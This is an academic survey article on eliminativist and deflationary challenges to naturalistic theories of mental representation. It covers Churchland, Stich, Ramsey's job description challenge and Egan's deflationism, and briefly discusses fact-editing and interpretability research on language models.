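# Deflationary and eliminativist challenges to naturalized representational content

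## Content, vehicles and the demand for a naturalistic account

In cognitive science, a mental representation is a state inside a person, animal or machine that stands for something else, usually something outside. Cognitive scientists constantly appeal to such states in their explanations. A researcher studying how a rat finds its way through a maze will look for a map of the maze in its brain, and a vision scientist will say that certain cells represent edges. Machine-learning researchers have adopted the same vocabulary for the activations of neural networks.

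*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) uses an approaching taxi to illustrate a puzzle about representation. The taxi is in the street, but the state that lets a pedestrian step out of its way is inside the pedestrian's head. How does that state come to be about the taxi? The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano gave the question its modern form in 1874, when he made "direction toward an object" the mark of the mental. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, and they call what a state represents its content.

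Naturalistic theories of content try to explain intentionality in terms of causes, biological functions or shared structure, rather than treating it as a basic fact about the universe. They face two broad kinds of challenge. Eliminativists hold that some posit of the theory of mind, such as belief or content, does not exist and should be dropped from the theory. Deflationists consider talk of content legitimate and useful, but deny that it describes any substantive relation between a state and the world.

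### Vehicle and content

On a paper map of a town, the ink is the vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing. The content is how the ink represents the town to be, for instance with the church north of the river. This content has an accuracy condition, which is met if the church is north of the river. Otherwise, the map misrepresents the town. If the townspeople move the church to the south bank, the ink and the content stay the same, but the map is now wrong.

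In a working system, only the vehicles of representation have causal effects. Egan illustrates this in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* with an adding machine, in which two physical states together cause a third. One mapping sorts the machine's physical states into types, which serve as numerals, and a second mapping assigns a number to each type. The machine adds if, whenever it is in the states assigned *n* and *m*, it goes into the state assigned *n* + *m*. The numbers play no part in causing these transitions.

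This is why one can study a vehicle without first settling its content. Martínez recommends the word "vehicle" for talking about a state that might carry content without taking a stand on what it carries, or whether it carries anything. The neutral usage matters here because some of the philosophers in this dispute accept the states that neuroscientists describe and reject only their contents.

Egan also describes an animal with an inner state, S, that cats usually trigger. On a dark night, a large rat triggers it instead. If S means *cat*, its accuracy condition is not met, and the animal has misrepresented the rat as a cat. If S means *cat or large rat in bad light*, the condition is met, and the animal has made no mistake. The rat, the darkness and the firing neurons are the same under both descriptions, so whatever makes one of them correct must be something other than these facts.

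### What a theory of content has to deliver

Egan sets out four constraints on an account of content for cognitive neuroscience, all of which she takes to be widely accepted.

The account should assign determinate contents, specific enough to settle which of several co-occurring things a state represents. It should allow for error. It should be naturalistic, which philosophers usually take to require at least a sufficient condition for having a particular content, stated without notions like meaning or aboutness. Finally, it should fit how scientists assign contents. Vision scientists, for example, treat early visual states as representing light intensities and later ones as representing depth and the orientation of surfaces. Martínez adds that a theory is mistaken if it implies that activity in the colour-sensitive brain area V4 represents only activity in some earlier visual area, and never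 the yellow of the taxi.

The naturalistic constraint rests on the conviction that meaning is not among the basic physical ingredients of the world, so content must consist in facts of some other sort. As the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote in 1987, in a passage that Egan quotes, "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." The constraint also rules out some shortcuts, such as letting scientists decide which conditions count as normal. The rings in a tree stump are a good guide to the tree's age provided that the tree grew in normal conditions, without severe droughts or fires. If the scientists who study the tree decide what is normal, Martínez observes, the result is a theory of what the rings represent for the scientists, while many philosophers wanted to know what a state represents for the system that has it. A scientist's decision also has content, so a theory that relies on such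 decisions presupposes what it is meant to explain.

Egan argues that a theory of content either meets both the determinacy and error requirements or meets neither. S was wrong last night only if a condition it requires did not hold. If a theory does not determine whether S requires a cat or just something that is either a cat or a large rat, it also does not determine whether the rat caused a mistake.

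According to the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Martínez notes that nobody has ever endorsed this theory, but its failure is instructive. Suppose a state S is supposed to represent cats, but a rat sometimes causes it. The theory then implies that S means *cat or rat*, so applying S to the rat is not an error. The same happens with a small fox or a cat-shaped cushion, because anything that causes S becomes part of its content. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the resulting content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) draws the same conclusion as Egan, that explaining how a state gets its content and explaining how it can be wrong are a single task.

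The discussion so far concerns which content a state has. A prior question is what makes something a representation at all, which Martínez calls the representational status question. A theory could do well on one question and badly on the other. Most researchers grant that some activity in the visual system represents and that a river pebble does not. They disagree about many cases in between, including the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signals that bacteria use to gauge their own numbers.

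### Three naturalistic theories

Informational theories start from covariance, a reliable statistical link between a state and a condition in the world. Fred Dretske gave the strictest version in 1981. As Rupert explains in *Representation and Mental Representation*, a state *v* carries the information that *i* when P(*i* | *v*) = 1, so that, given the laws of nature and suitable background conditions, *v* never occurs without *i*. Such information cannot be false. If horses sometimes trigger a creature's cow-state, the state carries only the information that a cow, a horse or some other trigger is present. An informational theory therefore needs a further condition to explain why the state represents only cows. Dretske's early proposal was to consider only a learning period in which nothing but cows triggers the state. Fodor proposed an asymmetry in which horses trigger the state only because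 cows do, while cows would still trigger it even if horses did not.

According to teleosemantics, content depends on function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured hearts for the pumping, so a heart that thumps without pumping is malfunctioning. Teleosemanticists hope to explain misrepresentation in terms of malfunction, or of the conditions under which a function succeeds. In Ruth Millikan's version, first set out in 1984, a representation passes between a producer and a consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, so the slap means *danger, here, now*, and a slap with no danger is a false alarm. Learning can also supply functions. Dretske later proposed that the cow-state comes to represent cows when cows, and not horses, reward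 the behaviour it produces.

Structural theories hold that a state or set of states represents a domain by sharing its relational structure, as a map does. The distances between marks on a map follow the same pattern as the distances between places in the town, so a traveller can use the map to learn about the town. Robert Cummins, William Ramsey and Oron Shagrir have each defended a version, and the favourite biological example is the "cognitive map" in a rat's hippocampus. Resemblance alone is not enough for representation, because it runs both ways. The town also resembles the map but does not represent it. The same pattern may also occur in many other places. Structural theorists therefore add a condition about use, that a structure represents the thing whose layout it helps the system deal with.

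The three approaches can be combined. Dretske's later theory is both informational and teleosemantic, and Millikan's mapping between signals and situations is a kind of shared structure. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory accepts both information and structural correspondence as relations a system can exploit.

Naturalistic accounts of content also differ in what they set out to explain. Rupert distinguishes an older group of theorists, who mainly wanted a naturalistic account of beliefs and desires, from a newer group who want a foundation for cognitive science, whether or not it vindicates beliefs. The visual system's record of an edge is very different from the belief that the bank closes at five, so an argument against one may not apply to the other.

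### The frog

The standard test case is a frog. When a small dark thing moves across its field of view, an inner state occurs and the frog's tongue shoots out. In the frog's usual surroundings, small dark moving things are very often flies, and flies are food. Does the state represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing?

When the frog is catching flies, its representation is correct under every candidate content, but other stimuli can make it correct under some candidates and incorrect under others.

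| What triggers the state | Content: *fly* | Content: *frog food* | Content: *small dark moving thing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Another edible insect, small, dark and moving | error | accurate | accurate |
| A small dark pellet rolling past | error | error | accurate |
| An experimenter's hand, seen by a frog with brain damage | error | error | error |

The bottom row describes real behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch a hand, or even their own limbs. All three candidates class that as a mistake, so a person could be sure the damaged frog is in error without knowing which content is right. The pellet is harder because the candidates disagree about whether it is a mistake.

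Each candidate has defenders. Millikan's theory gives *frog food*, because the tongue-snapping system has done its job of feeding frogs only when food was there. Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics looks at what a sensory system has the function of responding to. It gives *small dark moving thing*, because a frog's eyes and brain are not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. Martínez has elsewhere defended something close to *fly*, arguing that the natural kind explains why the other properties regularly occur together. Egan holds that the choice depends on what the theorist is trying to explain, and she bases much of her case for deflationism on that claim.

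### Two senses of "representation"

Much of the dispute depends on how much we require of a representation. In a thin sense, a state represents something if it covaries with it, or if an observer can decode one from the other. Tree rings represent age in this sense, but nothing in the tree reads the rings, and the tree does nothing differently because of them. If drought has left a tree with too few rings, a forester who counts them will misjudge its age, but it would be odd to say that the tree has made a mistake.

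In a thick sense, a state represents something if a system uses the state as a stand-in for it and the state can be inaccurate about it. A traveller's map is a representation in this sense, and the map in the rat's hippocampus is too, if structural theorists are right. Evidence for representation in the thin sense is often easy to get, because researchers can record the state and the condition and measure how well one predicts the other. The thick sense requires more than this, and the disputes are over what else it requires and how often brains meet those requirements.

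### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Sceptical remarks about mental representation tend to blur together, so it helps to attach names to them.

Eliminative materialism, which Paul Churchland defended in 1981, holds that there are no beliefs. He thought that everyday psychology, with its beliefs and desires, was a poor enough theory that a mature science would replace it. The claim is only about beliefs and related states such as desires, so it could be true of a creature even if cells in its visual cortex represented edges.

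Hardly anyone in this debate claims without restriction that there are no representations. Ramsey argues that many of the states scientists call representations don't function as representations and are only causal relays, passing an effect along as a row of dominoes does. He exempts structures that work like maps. Anthony Chemero, who favours explaining behaviour through the coupling of body and environment, also denies that certain models of cognition posit representations. Both mean representation in the thick sense, and neither needs to deny that brain states covary with things.

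Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, the leading radical enactivists, hold that basic forms of cognition involve vehicles without content. An animal's inner states respond to its surroundings, and evolution may have shaped them to do so, but in Hutto and Myin's view this does not give the states accuracy conditions. "Vehicle" here has the neutral sense that Martínez gives it. Hutto and Myin would not call such states vehicles of representation, since they use "representation" only for states that have content. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, a chapter on what deflationism would mean for the enactivist position, argues only that the deflationists' arguments, if they hold up, give reason to think that *some* forms of cognition are contentless.

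Egan holds something close to the view that content is real only relative to an interpretation. In her Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she writes that mental states have meaning and accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, a description in terms of content that a theorist adopts for some purpose. The same kind of state might have had a different content, or none. Although that last remark can sound enactivist, Egan keeps content as a useful description, whereas Hutto and Myin want to remove it from the account of basic minds. She also denies that representations are a convenient fiction, because fictional things cause nothing, whereas the vehicles are as real as genes. She declines the label "interpretivism", usually associated with Daniel Dennett, because the vehicles play their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them.

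Realists about content reject the fourth claim, and they reject the second and third for at least some inner states. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes realism as the view that scientists' talk of representation is literally true and that the mind has components comparable to maps. Such a realist need not defend beliefs, and could agree with Churchland that everyday psychology is a failed theory while still holding that the frog's brain gets something wrong when the pellet rolls by.

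## Eliminative materialism: the case that beliefs and desires do not exist

People explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. A man takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as *that it will rain*. They call the everyday theory or practice that uses them folk psychology. Eliminative materialists deny that these states exist. They often compare them to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Chemists eventually discovered that phlogiston did not exist, rather than that it had surprising properties.

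In *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, Sprevak (2011) identifies a common pattern in eliminativist arguments. The eliminativist says what a thing must be like to count as a belief, then argues that nothing is like that, and concludes that there are no beliefs. Critics have attacked every step, even the final inference, which seems harmless.

### Churchland's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He first claims that folk psychology is an empirical theory, with laws that everyone uses but hardly anyone states. For example, someone who fears that *p* wants *p* not to be so, and someone who believes that *p* and that if *p* then *q* will also believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. Churchland compares these laws with those of physics. "Believes that *p*" needs a proposition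 to complete it, just as "has a mass of *n*" needs a number. Folk-psychological laws use relations between propositions, such as entailment, just as physical laws use relations between numbers.

Churchland rejects the objection that people can tell by introspection that they have beliefs. If folk psychology is a theory, Churchland argues, people apply it to themselves as well as to others, so introspection is only as reliable as the theory. Ancient observers were just as certain that they could see the heavens turning, and they were mistaken.

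He then argues that folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, the speed of memory or the ability to catch a ball on the run. Learning is a particular problem because folk psychology treats it as storing and handling propositional attitudes, but doing so is itself a skill that has to be learned, and infants and animals learn a great deal without language.

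He thinks the history of folk psychology also counts against it. People once explained the wind by its anger and the river by its generosity, but over the last two or three thousand years they have stopped explaining anything except the higher animals this way. Even with those, he thinks we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscence have grown into a connected account of the human animal in which beliefs and desires have no visible place.

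Churchland's conclusion is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He says folk psychology is a serious candidate for outright elimination, but that the evidence so far doesn't support a stronger claim.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Nobody cites beliefs and desires to explain why people need sleep, so folk psychology's failure to explain it shows only that the theory of mind is incomplete, and an incomplete theory can still be true of what it covers. The complaint about learning is more damaging, because beliefs are among the things people acquire by learning.

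Folk psychology also predicts behaviour remarkably well, as Churchland admits. He suspects that some of this success comes from applying the theory selectively and forcing interpretations to fit, and he points to the alchemists, whose practical skill owed more to apprenticeship than to their theory of spirits in matter. The comparison seems weak. If you tell a stranger that the bridge is closed, you can predict that she will drive the other way, even if you have never seen anyone react to that sentence. Alchemical theory gave few comparable predictions. Such predictions do not prove that beliefs exist, but an eliminativist needs to explain why they are right.

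Churchland's analogy with alchemy works better against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects rather than its material. Functionalists argued that neuroscience could not displace beliefs because it describes only the material. Churchland imagines an alchemist who borrows this defence. The alchemist says that being "ensouled by mercury" is just being in a state that makes a thing reflect light and liquefy under heat, so chemistry cannot refute alchemy. Since the defence would have saved alchemy, it does not show that a theory is any good. Churchland accepts that the right account of cognition might be functional, but he doubts that folk psychology is that account.

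### The charge of self-refutation

Some critics argue that nobody can coherently assert eliminative materialism. They say a statement is meaningless noise unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminative materialism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so any statement of the theory is meaningless and cannot be true.

Churchland replies that this argument assumes a theory on which meaning depends on belief, and that theory is part of what he is challenging. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland, in which a seventeenth-century thinker denies that living things contain a vital spirit. An opponent answers that a man without vital spirit is dead and a dead man's words mean nothing, so the denial refutes itself. The opponent assumes without argument that life requires vital spirit.

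The reply succeeds against the charge as stated, but the eliminativist still needs another account of how sentences can be meaningful and true, and Churchland does not offer one in the paper. The need is more pressing for anyone who wants to eliminate content altogether, because calling folk psychology a false theory means saying that it misdescribes something. Someone who denies only that beliefs exist can still accept that other things, including sentences, have content.

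### Stich's syntactic psychology

Stephen Stich's 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. As Marras explains in a discussion of the book, Stich mainly objected that folk psychology's way of sorting mental states is too vague, and too dependent on the context and the observer, to be suitable for science.

Stich's central example, which he retells in *Replies to Critics*, is based on a real woman he calls Mrs T. When she was young, the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 deeply shocked her. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered at once that he was assassinated. But she could not say whether assassinated people die, what death is, or whether she was dead herself.

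Stich thought people would say that Mrs T does not believe McKinley was assassinated, and that their reason would be that too few of her other beliefs resembled their own. But her memory faded gradually, and nothing in the case marks the point at which she lost the belief. Whether she has it also depends on who is judging, since people differ in what they believe and so in how closely her beliefs resemble theirs. Stich did not want the laws of psychology to depend on such comparisons.

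He proposed a syntactic theory of the mind that does without content. Psychologists would map cognitive states to abstract syntactic objects, something like strings of symbols, and describe how the states interact purely in terms of the form of those strings. Similarly, a computer can sort a list of names alphabetically without any information about the people named, and a programmer can explain the sorting without mentioning them. A syntactic psychologist would explain Mrs T by recording which strings she still had and which transitions between them had stopped working, without considering whether one of them meant *McKinley was assassinated*.

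Stich later gave up much of this. He writes that he had assumed all serious psychology would gradually turn into computational theory, which it did not. Flourishing research on how people form biased judgements, and on how children come to understand other minds, is full of references to beliefs and desires. He admits he is puzzled that these sciences succeed with a notion as vague as he took content to be. He suggests as one possibility that psychologists use belief talk as a loose model, since loose models are useful in other sciences too. He also came to distrust his original evidence, which consisted of intuitions that he and a few colleagues and students had about cases like Mrs T's.

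### Two small networks

Stich's syntactic theory still allowed for separate, sentence-like states in the head. By 1990 he was considering connectionist models that seemed to have no such states. Connectionist models are networks of simple units, joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit's activity depends on the units that feed it and on a built-in adjustment called a bias. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that if networks of a certain kind turn out to be the best account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They take no position on whether such networks are the best account.

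They recognise that a bad theory can still be about real things, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. They suggest that eliminating a posit is reasonable when the new theory contains nothing similar enough to identify with it, and they concede that similarity is a judgement call. They therefore need to say what beliefs are like and show that these networks contain nothing of the sort.

They answer that folk psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Their examples illustrate two requirements for being functionally discrete.

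A person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay in place. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether he used one belief or the other, or both. On this view, a belief that someone holds can affect their reasoning on some occasions and not on others.

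Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to show what a system without discrete beliefs looks like. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each of 16 propositions as a string of 16 ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. Ten propositions were true, such as *dogs have fur*, and six were false, such as *fish have legs*. They adjusted the weights and biases with backpropagation, a standard learning procedure, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted *cats have legs* and rejected *cats have scales*, neither of which was in the training set.

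No unit or weight in Network A is reserved for the information that dogs have fur. Many weights contribute to each answer, and each of them also contributes to many other answers. Older models of memory often gave each proposition its own labelled node, so a researcher could delete one without affecting the others, or check which nodes a particular inference had used. Ramsey and colleagues argue that in Network A it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role.

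They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, *fish have eggs*. The two networks differed in many places, and the researchers could not match any part of the difference to the added proposition. They also concluded that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that these networks would have nothing useful in common in connectionist terms. People who believe that dogs have fur would therefore not form a psychological kind in connectionist theory, though they do in folk psychology.

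A belief might be a pattern of activity rather than a part of the network. When Network A receives *dogs have fur*, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and another proposition produces another pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time, and the pattern for that proposition occurs only when someone presents it. Some critics suggested that the belief is instead the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which does last. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is idle, as Clouseau's beliefs can be.

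### Does the conclusion follow?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that folk psychology treats beliefs as more or less discrete and that these networks have no separate part for each proposition, but she denies that the eliminativist conclusion follows. Ramsey and colleagues infer that a representation plays no causal role of its own because it is spread over many weights. To support that inference, they would need to show that spread-out representations have no effects, which they do not try to do.

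Egan compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say the gene causes the disease. The complex chemical structure that makes up the gene may be of no special interest to biochemists, and it may never appear as a unit in biochemical laws. Nobody concludes from this that the gene is unreal or does nothing. Similarly, a belief could be a single item in folk psychology without being a single item in the theory of networks.

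The comparison between the two networks is also weaker evidence than it looks. Network B was trained separately on all 17 propositions, so its different weights do not show that *fish have eggs* could not be added to Network A without changing its other answers. Henry's case is about that kind of change. Egan cites a simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

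Egan's broader reply is that folk psychology makes no claims about how the brain realises beliefs. By about age six, children can competently explain people by their beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they have any view about whether beliefs are separate structures in the head. Adults use folk psychology equally well whether they think beliefs are made of neurons or soul-stuff. She accepts that folk psychology could still be refuted. If Martian scientists were operating most human bodies by remote control, our explanations of those people's behaviour would be false, because their movements would not come from their own beliefs and desires. The discovery that memories are spread over many connections does not show anything of this kind.

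The reply works well for Henry and less well for Clouseau. Geneticists can study a gene's effects by comparing people who have it with people who lack it. But Clouseau has both beliefs, and the question is which one he used this time. Egan suggests that the current pattern of activity might explain which beliefs are active, but she does not show how to distinguish the two beliefs' contributions within one pattern. If there is no fact about which belief he used, one might conclude that Clouseau has no beliefs, or that folk psychology is wrong to expect an answer in every case. The second conclusion seems a much smaller revision.

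Egan has since extended this reply into the deflationary view that ascribing a belief means using a sentence to pick out an inner cause. Orlandi objects that a realist will want to know why "it is raining" picks out the cause of rain-related behaviour rather than the cause of uncontrollable laughter. The realist explains this by saying that the cause involves a representation of the rain. Orlandi's objection does not undermine the reply to Ramsey and colleagues, because a representation of the rain could also be spread over many weights.

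### Editing a single fact

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether their networks stored propositions discretely in some hidden way. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase only that sentence. They conceded that finding such a code in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but said it was up to critics to find one.

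Large language models have made the question practical. They are also networks that store information in weights, but they have billions of them. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This resembles Henry's case, since the aim is to change one item and leave the rest. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that knowing the layer where a standard tracing method located a fact did not help predict which layer was best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the researchers have found where the model stored the fact, because they may only have found a place from which they could override it.

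An edit would count as changing one belief only if the system gave the new answer however the question was worded and also changed its answers to questions that depend on it, such as which country a visitor to the tower should fly to, while unrelated answers stayed the same. Even a perfect edit would not settle which fact the system used in Clouseau's case. If researchers deleted the information about the hotel, the system could still conclude from the train that the butler was lying, whichever fact it had used before. They would have to trace the computation that led to the original conclusion.

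David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, a project he calls propositional interpretability. One goal is a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers. If beliefs must be discrete in the way Ramsey and colleagues require, its entries would be true only of systems with separable states that correspond to them. On Egan's account of belief, the log could be accurate even if every entry depended on the same weights.

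### Would a false theory mean no beliefs?

William Lycan pointed out that even if folk psychology is badly wrong, it does not follow that there are no beliefs. That conclusion also needs a premise about reference, the relation between a word and what it picks out. If "belief" refers to whatever fits the folk-psychological description, and nothing fits, then there are no beliefs. But on a causal-historical theory, a word can refer to the thing its use traces back to, even if speakers have always been wrong about that thing. "Belief" might then refer to real inner states that people have misdescribed, and Lycan expected something like this. Ramsey and colleagues thought his view too permissive, since the same reasoning would imply that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

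Stich took up the problem in his 1996 book *Deconstructing the Mind*. Deciding whether beliefs exist seemed to require first finding the right theory of reference, so he asked what would make such a theory right. Philosophers usually test theories of reference against intuitions about imaginary cases. These intuitions may come from an unstated theory of reference that ordinary speakers hold, and the philosopher's job may be to describe that theory. But a correct description of what people assume about reference would not settle what exists.

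Stich later worked out a shorter version of the point with Michael Bishop, and the two criticise the general strategy in *The Flight to Reference*. Suppose that a theory identifies some relation R between words and things, and that nothing stands in R to the word "belief". To conclude that there are no beliefs, one needs a further premise, which Stich states for any term *F*:

If nothing stands in relation R to the term "*F*", then there are no *F*s.

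Countless relations between words and things fail this condition, so anyone who uses R to draw conclusions about what exists must show that R meets it. Stich says he has no idea how to show this for the relation that ordinary speakers assume, and that as far as he knows, nobody else does either. He also looked to the sciences for an account of reference and found none that would help, though he later became less dismissive of linguistics. He concluded that the eliminativist argument is fatally flawed. Frank Jackson disagrees, and thinks such arguments can work if one chooses the theory of reference that matters for questions about what exists.

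Stich's objection does not prove that beliefs exist. Someone who defends beliefs by appealing to a causal-historical theory of reference needs a similar principle linking words to things. Without one, both sides still have to decide how different the states described by a mature science would have to be before we stopped calling them beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues called this a judgement call.

### Representation without sentences

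Churchland was more interested in what might replace belief. In 1981 he imagined a neuroscience that described a person's cognitive state as a "solid" in a space of four or five dimensions. A spoken sentence would be a one-dimensional projection of that solid and, like a shadow, would leave out most of the information about it. On this picture, people who explain behavior by beliefs and desires mistake these projections for the underlying cognitive processes.

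He later developed the idea in terms of activation vectors, which *Activation vectors versus propositional attitudes* (Churchland, 1992) contrasts with attitudes such as belief and desire. An activation vector is a list of the activity levels of a group of units, like the four numbers that *dogs have fur* produces in Network A. Used as coordinates, the numbers mark a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Churchland came to see such spaces as something like maps. Learning arranges the space so that similar things produce nearby points, and an animal recognises a thing when its brain activity falls in the right region.

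Churchland still held that the brain represents the world, as the subtitle of the 1992 paper, "how the brain represents reality", indicates. He had replaced sentence-like states with positions in a space, but a theory of content still has to explain what would make such a position a misrepresentation, just as it does for the frog's inner state.

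## Ramsey's challenge: what must a state do to count as a representation?

Churchland took it for granted that activation vectors represent things. William Ramsey, who together with Stich and Garon had argued that certain networks contain nothing that qualifies as a belief, came to doubt that such networks contain representations of any kind. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, he kept asking how the nodes and connections of the new networks functioned as representations. People often shrugged and asked what else the nodes and connections could be doing. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that they could be doing something much more ordinary, such as passing an effect from one part of the system to another.

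### The job description

Ramsey thinks philosophers have concentrated on what gives a representation its content and have neglected how a physical state comes to function as a representation. He calls the task of explaining this the job description challenge. A theory that meets it must explain both what fixes a state's content and how having that content matters to what the state does.

A state could have content and effects without its content helping to explain those effects. Rupert illustrates this with an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The words she sings have meaning, but that meaning may have nothing to do with why the glass broke.

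Ramsey's demands, as he and his commentators describe them, come to five conditions:

1. The state has content of its own. Ink on a map gets its content from the people who make and read maps, and a mental representation can't borrow its content in this way.
2. The state interacts causally with other states of the system.
3. Its content is relevant to how the system works, or to the best explanation of how it works.
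4. Its role is recognisably representational by everyday standards, which people apply to maps, books, hand signals and compass needles. A role that almost anything could fill would make it trivial to say that minds contain representations.
5. The account explains the role in causal or computational terms, without an inner reader who interprets the state.

Sprevak points out that Ramsey's argument depends mostly on the demand for relevant content. Ramsey applies his standards to four notions of representation. He finds two of them, input-output representation and structural representation, in classical computational theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of discrete symbols according to rules. He thinks both meet the challenge. Connectionists and neuroscientists more often rely on receptor representation and tacit representation, and he thinks neither meets it.

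### Symbols and models

Ramsey's example of input-output representation is multiplication. A system multiplies if it turns numerals for two numbers into a numeral for their product. Suppose it multiplies 4 by 3 by adding 4 to a running total three times. The part that adds counts as an adder only if the states that enter and leave it stand for numbers. Otherwise, a psychologist could describe the physical changes in that part but not explain how they contribute to multiplication. Classical theorists explain complicated abilities by dividing them into simpler tasks, so they need the inputs and outputs of the inner steps to be representations too.

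A structural representation is part of a model inside the system. Ramsey imagines someone who has to work out how the members of a large family are related. She writes down their names, draws arrows for relations such as "married to" and "child of", and uses the diagram to discover relations she didn't know about. If meaningless symbols replace the names and relations, a machine that follows the arrows by rule can still give correct answers without understanding what a family is. It succeeds because the diagram has the same pattern of relations as the family, with symbols standing in for its members. If the symbol for Bob had nothing to do with Bob, we would have no reason to expect the machine's answers to be true of him.

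### Receptors and relays

A receptor is a state that some condition reliably causes. The standard examples are the cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular orientations. Neuroscientists commonly say that such a cell represents an edge.

Ramsey replies that many things respond reliably to specific conditions without representing them. The immune system reacts to infections, for example, but we don't usually say that its job is to represent them. If a reliable response were enough, the claim that cognition involves representations would mean only that particular conditions trigger cognitive states, a thesis Ramsey calls "remarkably boring".

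Dretske's later theory also requires that the system came to use the state because of what it indicates. Ramsey answers with the firing pin of a gun. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin strikes the cartridge and the gun fires. The pin's movement depends reliably on the trigger, and gunmakers include a pin for that reason, so it seems to meet Dretske's requirement. But the pin only passes on the effect of pulling the trigger, and we can explain why the gun fired without saying that the pin represents the trigger.

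Ramsey thinks the same is true of the edge cell. An edge appears, the cell fires, and its firing affects other cells. On his view, the cell is a relay, because we can replace "the cell represents an edge" with "edges reliably make the cell fire" and keep every step of the explanation.

Ramsey also questions Dretske's assumption that if a system uses something because it carries information, then its function is to carry information. Someone who plants a tree for shade relies on a dependable connection between the tree and the shade. But the tree's function is to block the sun, and it can do that without informing anyone.

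To compare receptors with structural representations, Ramsey imagines two driverless cars on a winding track with walls. Car A has rods sticking out of its front bumper. When a wall pushes in a rod, a mechanism steers the car away. Car B has a rudder that follows a groove with the same curves as the track, and the rudder's angle controls the front wheels. According to Ramsey, Car A's rods are relays, but each part of Car B's groove stands in for a part of the track.

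Ramsey admits that one could also describe Car B in purely causal terms, and claims only that it is more natural and useful to treat the groove as a stand-in. An important difference between the cars gives the distinction a firmer basis than this seems to. The walls steer Car A, so the causes of its turns also explain why it turns where the track does. An engineer could describe every contact between Car B's rudder and the groove without explaining why the car, which the walls don't steer, stays on the track. That explanation also has to mention that the groove and the track have the same shape.

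A sceptic could apply Ramsey's own test to the groove. Perhaps the groove's having the same shape as the track explains everything that its standing in for the track was supposed to explain. Defenders of structural representation therefore have to show that the groove's content explains something that the match in shape does not.

### Know-how in the weights

In a network like Network A, the information is spread over the weights, which enable the network to give the right answers. Some researchers therefore say that the weights as a whole tacitly represent the network's knowledge.

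Ramsey thinks this confuses representing something with being disposed to behave in a certain way. A sieve's structure disposes it to let sand through and hold back gravel, and we can explain this without saying the mesh represents the sizes of the grains. Similarly, a network's weights might make it accept *dogs have fur* without representing that dogs have fur. Ramsey also doubts that the same weights can represent many distinct facts at once.

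This goes further than the 1990 argument, in which the absence of separable states counted only against beliefs. Researchers could have accepted that argument and still described the weights as a less sentence-like kind of representation.

### What would follow

Ramsey concludes that much of connectionism and cognitive neuroscience is not representational, even though researchers in these fields constantly talk about representations. He doesn't conclude that their theories are false or that classical theories are true. He thinks that whether the brain uses representations is an open empirical question, and that many of the newer theories could succeed without them.

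Ramsey thinks researchers would have to reconsider the history of their field. Some behaviourists, including Clark Hull, already posited inner states that came between a stimulus and a response before the "cognitive revolution" of the mid-twentieth century, which is supposed to have replaced behaviourism with theories of inner representation. If most of the states researchers now call representations do no more than Hull's did, psychologists have been moving back toward behaviourism without noticing.

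Ramsey also argues that these theories, if true, would support eliminative materialism, because beliefs are representations. This seems to follow only if the theories cover belief, not just processes such as edge detection.

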